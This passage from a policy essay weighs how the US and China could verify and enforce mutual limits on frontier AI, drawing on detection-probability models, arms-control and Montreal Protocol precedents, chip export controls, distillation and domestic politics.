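This rearranges to d ≥ G / (G + P). If G is 10 and P is 30, inspectors need at least a 25% chance of catching the cheat. Three independent methods with a 10% chance each would together have a 27% chance, which is just enough. This is a good reason to use several imperfect methods. In practice the methods may not be independent, because a government that can silence its engineers can probably also get them to tamper with a meter.

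The 25% is also a minimum, since the formula assumes that a country caught cheating loses what it gained. If it could keep what it had learned, the chance of detection would have to be at least 33%. False alarms also raise the figure, because they punish honest countries. If an honest country had a 5% chance of being penalized anyway, inspectors would need about a 29% chance of catching a real cheat. The size of the gain from cheating matters most. A government that thought secret AI would let it dominate its rivals might put G at 90 instead of 10, and the chance of detection would then have to be 75%.

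### Catching a cheat early

How quickly checks detect cheating matters, as well as how often they detect it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models two powers that keep an agreement until one secretly breaks it. When the other finds out, it abandons the agreement too, and both race to develop advanced AI. The cheater's only advantage is the lead it built before it was detected. It would have little more than a 50% chance of winning if detection took a few days, but might be almost certain to win if detection took two years.

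In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, while losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. W is the value of winning, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the cheat's chance of winning if it doesn't. Cheating does not pay if:

W × (1 − c) × w < 1

With W at 1.5 and c at 10%, the agreement is stable as long as w, a country's chance of winning, is below 74%. Cheating would make sense only if a country were about three times as likely to win as to lose. Aarne and Petrie think fast checks could plausibly prevent such a large lead.

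They acknowledge that the result depends a good deal on how much a country values winning. If W is 2, the limit falls to 56%, barely better than an even race. Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes cheating look riskier than it may be. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the original limit of 74% would fall to about 68%.

Aarne and Petrie also consider chips that would enforce an agreement by blocking banned work. These could give a successful cheat a longer lead than inspections would, even though they sound safer. If one country found a way to unlock its chips, its rival's would stay locked until the rival found a way too. Under an agreement that relied only on checking, the rival could respond immediately, but both countries would still have all their chips and could start a very fast race overnight.

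### A treaty with inspections and one without

During the Cold War, inspections helped the United States and the Soviet Union check that both were keeping the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side listed its missiles and where it kept them. Inspectors confirmed the lists, watched the missiles' destruction and could return at short notice. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

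Inspectors also lived beside one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so the Americans installed an X-ray scanner at the gate. The scanner let them check for the banned missile without taking the permitted one apart. Proof-based methods are meant to allow a similar kind of check for AI.

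The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspectors might not have found the missile, because they visited only declared sites, but by then the two countries had no routine way to settle the dispute.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has never had inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had little firm evidence of the programme's size until a senior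 Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

The lack of inspections is only part of the explanation, because biological weapons are also much harder to inspect. A missile is large and has one purpose, whereas a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon. Countries spent years negotiating inspections for the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets. AI companies could make the same two objections.

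Rivals can sometimes overcome such objections by testing the equipment together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, both countries ratified a treaty that had been pending since 1974. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of checking an agreement. A modest first experiment could be to meter a data centre that runs only publicly available models, so that neither side would risk revealing secrets.

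For now, inspectors could check the largest training runs much as they check missiles, because the runs need equipment that can be counted and sites that are hard to hide. Research on a few chips is already harder to check, as biological weapons research is, and training will become harder to check too as it needs less compute. An agreement would therefore be easiest to check if countries made it soon.

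## What could bring unwilling countries to agree, and keep them in?

Good inspections will not persuade a government that would rather race. In the earlier illustration with two states, a state that put its chance of losing control at 5% scored 5 points more by racing, whatever its rival did. A penalty of more than 5 points for racing, or a reward of more than 5 points for holding back, would change its choice. The penalty has to depend on that choice, because a state that suffers it either way still scores 5 points more by racing.

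Much of the current American pressure on China gives it no reason to agree to limits on AI, because China would face that pressure whether or not it agreed.

### Chips as a threat

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. China's resistance to second place would make it harder for that threat to work. If a deal froze the present gap and China counted that as a loss of 3 points, keeping China in would take more than 8 points of pressure or reward, instead of 5. The United States would therefore probably have to combine the threat with an offer.

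Amodei also wants a deal with China, but he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates. On 7 December he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, explains this camp's reasoning that if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, and that chip controls can slow China without its consent.

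Used this way, export controls are insurance in case talks fail, whereas Goldstein and Salib want to use them as a bargaining tool. The United States would struggle to do both, because insurance has to stay in place and a bargaining tool works only if China can get the controls lifted by agreeing. Anthropic credits the controls with helping to defend the democracies' lead in computing power, but they also hold back its Chinese competitors, which gives Amodei a commercial interest in them.

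### The rule before Shenzhen

American chip policy changed direction within a year. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia and other companies could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). The offer covered Nvidia's H200 but not its newest chips. Rules issued in January let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sold in the United States, possibly 2 million chips, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026).

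The Carnegie Endowment noted that Trump seemed to have got nothing from China in return. AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* quotes Reuters reporting that Chinese companies, following guidance from Beijing, had yet to complete their purchases in May 2026. American conditions on security and military use had also delayed them.

In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in data centres outside China. Under the new rule, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already above it have 90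 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that chips will end up in China. It mostly exempts American companies operating in those countries.

Domestic events partly explain the timing. A week earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China (Tang, 2026, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*). But the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

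### Do controls destroy trust?

China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Two days later Xi met Trump as planned and called for closer coordination on AI safety, so the controls did not stop the leaders from talking. An agreement that put inspectors in data centres would require far more cooperation than a meeting, and there is no comparable evidence on whether controls would prevent such an agreement.

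The damage to trust may be greater among the people in China whose support a deal would need. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) say that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who don't are both trying to contain China. The article appeared in a state newspaper, but the experts' view has some basis, since Amodei says openly that he wants to keep the American lead. Fudan University describes a coalition of the United States and its allies, with tighter chip controls, as central to his policy proposals.

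Some Chinese engineers share the suspicion. In September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote a widely read blog post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone. He was also unhappy about the race and expected to lose his own speciality to it, but he thought holding back would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on. A credible mutual limit would address his concern about other companies, but a limit that Anthropic had designed to preserve its lead would confirm his distrust.

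Wagman replies that an agreement does not need trust, only enough confidence that the other side is also constrained. This is right about compliance, but it does less to address the suspicion that the terms themselves are unfair, which inspections cannot resolve.

Mark Beall, who once directed AI strategy at the Pentagon, thinks pressure helps. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he recalls that the Chinese advisers and laboratory directors he met in May 2026 all complained about export controls before proposing to talk about managing risk. He wants the two countries to compete without restraint on chips and models while coordinating on a few dangers that neither can handle alone. He says the Geneva talks of 2024 produced nothing because the United States had no leverage. But the United States already had strict chip controls in 2024, and by May 2026 it had loosened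 them to allow H200 sales. The complaints show that the controls hurt, but not that China would accept limits on AI to have them lifted.

### How large is the American lead?

A threat to cut off China's access to chips is only as strong as China's need for them. In April 2026, AI Frontiers estimated that the United States had 9 to 12 times as much total computing power as China. The American lead in models is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American models on public sale.

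Rhodium Group estimates how the gap in computing power could change under two American policies. Its figures differ from those of AI Frontiers because they compare all AI computing power in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use.

| American policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking struggles | Lead in 2030 if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China regulated access to American chips | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
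| Enforce strict controls and end H200 sales | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium thinks a mixed outcome between the two is most likely. By 2030, the success of China's own factories will matter at least as much as American policy. Opponents of controls, including Huang, argue that tightening them only speeds up China's drive for self-reliance. That drive began long before the controls, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, and China's reluctance to buy H200s suggests that relaxing the controls would not end it. The controls could not prevent it either. So the threat that Goldstein and Salib recommend is probably stronger now than it will be in 2030.

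A chip embargo is also slow to take effect, because chips last for years. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the United States tightened its controls in 2023. A country that broke a 90-day waiting period would have finished the work it was supposed to delay long before an embargo hurt it. China can restrict trade too. In 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need.

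### The dispute over distillation

Chinese companies can also narrow the gap without more chips through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

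Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

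Whether Chinese companies could overtake American ones during an American slowdown depends partly on how much they rely on distillation. If they rely mainly on it, they cannot get far ahead of the American models they copy, so the slowdown would hold them back too. They could overtake if they rely on it only a little. American officials who stress distillation therefore have less reason than they think to fear a pause, at least at first.

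An agreement would need a rule on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Without such a rule, a company could keep to a limit on training compute and still gain dangerous abilities by distilling a model from a country that had used more. Distillation is hard to spot because the questions sent to the model can look much like an ordinary customer's.

### What the Montreal Protocol did to outsiders

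The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Later, they also had to stop selling the chemicals to non-members and stop buying products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member was exempt if it showed that it was following the treaty's rules.

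The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these measures changed the incentives. Otherwise, a country could have stayed out, attracted factories from countries that had joined, and still benefited from the repaired ozone layer. The measures made staying out more expensive with each new member. They also kept members in, because leaving would have brought the same penalties.

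Trade pressure was not enough to persuade the largest developing countries. China and India held out for money and joined in 1991 and 1992, after members created a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply. Every UN member state has since joined.

Chips could provide similar leverage over most of the world. The countries that make advanced chips, the memory they need and the machines that print them could agree to supply only countries that accept limits on AI. Malaysia or Brazil would then have little choice but to accept, and a company could not avoid the limits by moving its training there. The November rule requires licenses for chip exports to both countries because of smuggling, so neither can lift the requirement by adopting safety rules. Under a rule on the Montreal model, they could get chips by accepting the limits.

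The comparison is weaker for China, which makes some of its own chips and whose membership matters most. Industry also found substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals fairly quickly, so complying became cheap. The equivalent for AI would be capable systems that people can reliably control. Many such systems exist at today's level of ability, but nobody can yet certify that people could reliably control a much more powerful one.

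### Paying countries to hold back

A reward changes a state's choice as well as a penalty does, but the side offering a reward has to deliver it when the offer works, whereas the side threatening a penalty has to carry it out when the threat fails.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is built on a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and in return gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. A known weakness is that technology supplied for peaceful use can help a country build weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

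States that gave up building frontier AI could receive access to other countries' models, cheap computing power, or help adapting models to their own languages. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer that breaks the agreement. But the customer may not want to depend on a supplier that can cut it off. Any government offered access to American models in exchange for not building its own would remember the June export controls on Fable 5, which also shut out citizens of allied countries. The promise of access would be more dependable if the country held copies of the models on its own soil, but those copies would be easier to steal or alter.

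China would want something else, because it already has good models. H200 chips were the obvious reward, but Beijing's reluctance to buy them suggests they are worth less to it than Washington assumed. An agreement that let China keep developing controllable systems, and did not keep it permanently behind the United States, might be worth more to it. The United States would then have to give up more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty would give up America's technological lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think racing would be worse, but an American president would have to persuade voters and shareholders of that.

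### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher method, "mutual assured AI malfunction", in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). States would not try to dominate the world through AI because they would expect rivals to disable the project, first by covert sabotage and in the extreme case by attacking data centres. The paper argues that this already roughly describes the situation, because large data centres are easy targets.

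The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate. But under this proposal, states would threaten to attack first, over something a rival is building. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND criticised the proposal in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, partly because such preventive attacks could escalate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war a particular danger when a state cannot credibly promise not to use advanced AI to dominate others, but they allow that carefully designed deterrence might help discourage racing.

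Another problem is that states may misjudge how close a rival is to superintelligence and so strike too early or too late, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Secret sites would make this worse, since a state cannot threaten a data centre it has not found. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest reducing the dangers by building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance what would provoke a response.

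Deterrence therefore needs much of what a treaty needs: agreed limits, reliable information and a way to explain an accident. A government that could get these would usually do better to use them for an agreement, keeping sabotage as an unstated last resort. The one real advantage of deterrence is that it does not require the rival to sign a treaty.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House predict that only a crisis will bring rapid progress, and they base this on earlier disasters. They point to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to international safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to tougher rules for banks. The WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 led to stronger national cybersecurity agencies. They cite Covid-19 as a cautionary case because countries responded in a disjointed way.

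Their main lesson is that crises produce better rules when the institutions and expertise already exist. Chernobyl is a good example. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors picked up the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had negotiated a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, helped by guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before.

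They recommend preparing for AI in the same way. Besides draft treaties and emergency contacts, they want governments to give AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis, and to decide in advance what conditions would trigger those powers. They also want investment in tools for shutting models down, and better channels for companies to share what they know. Most of this would be useful even without a crisis, which is a good reason to do it.

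The cases give less hope that countries will agree to limit what they build. After Chernobyl, countries quickly accepted a duty to warn each other, but the accident did not stop them from building reactors. The incidents of 2026 have had a similar effect so far. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) says fears of catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, which agreed on an incident channel. The White House Accord followed within days, and Australia began planning a law. None of these measures stops anyone from building an uncontrollable system.

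Even this effect may be smaller than it looks, since China had announced new AI talks in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. Trump seemed unmoved. On 13 September he likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" and said the scenarios they described would not happen, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026).

The attack did very little damage, so it did not test the claim that a severe crisis would bring agreement. A worse attack might bring agreement, but it might also lead each government to blame the other and speed up its own programme, especially if they disagreed about whose system had caused the damage. A severe loss of control could also be permanent, with no later negotiation possible.

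### Voters, company leaders and investors

American voters are more worried about AI than their president is. In an AP-NORC poll in early October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. According to *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), majorities in every party and age group thought it was too fast.

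The figures do not show support for a treaty. People who want AI to slow down may be worried about jobs, electricity bills or inequality, and politicians could respond to those concerns by restricting data centres or taxing the companies. Voters do have some power. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and Rhodium notes that a backlash against data centres was growing at the time. But this pressure acts mainly on Washington, because China's leaders do not face a comparable election. By itself, it is more likely to slow the United States alone than to produce a mutual limit.

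Company leaders have made it easier for politicians to discuss slowing AI development. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares on the promise of a market worth $30 trillion.

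Investors put in money expecting growth, and they have allies in government. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The government also takes a quarter of Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China, so restricting that trade would cost both of them money.

Johnson and Amodei disagree about regulation, but both oppose an American halt while China carries on. If China offered to accept a limit that others could check, Amodei's objection would have little force, and Johnson would have to say whether he had any objection besides competition. The United States could make the same kind of offer first, with a limit that took effect only once China had adopted it too, so neither country would slow down if China refused.
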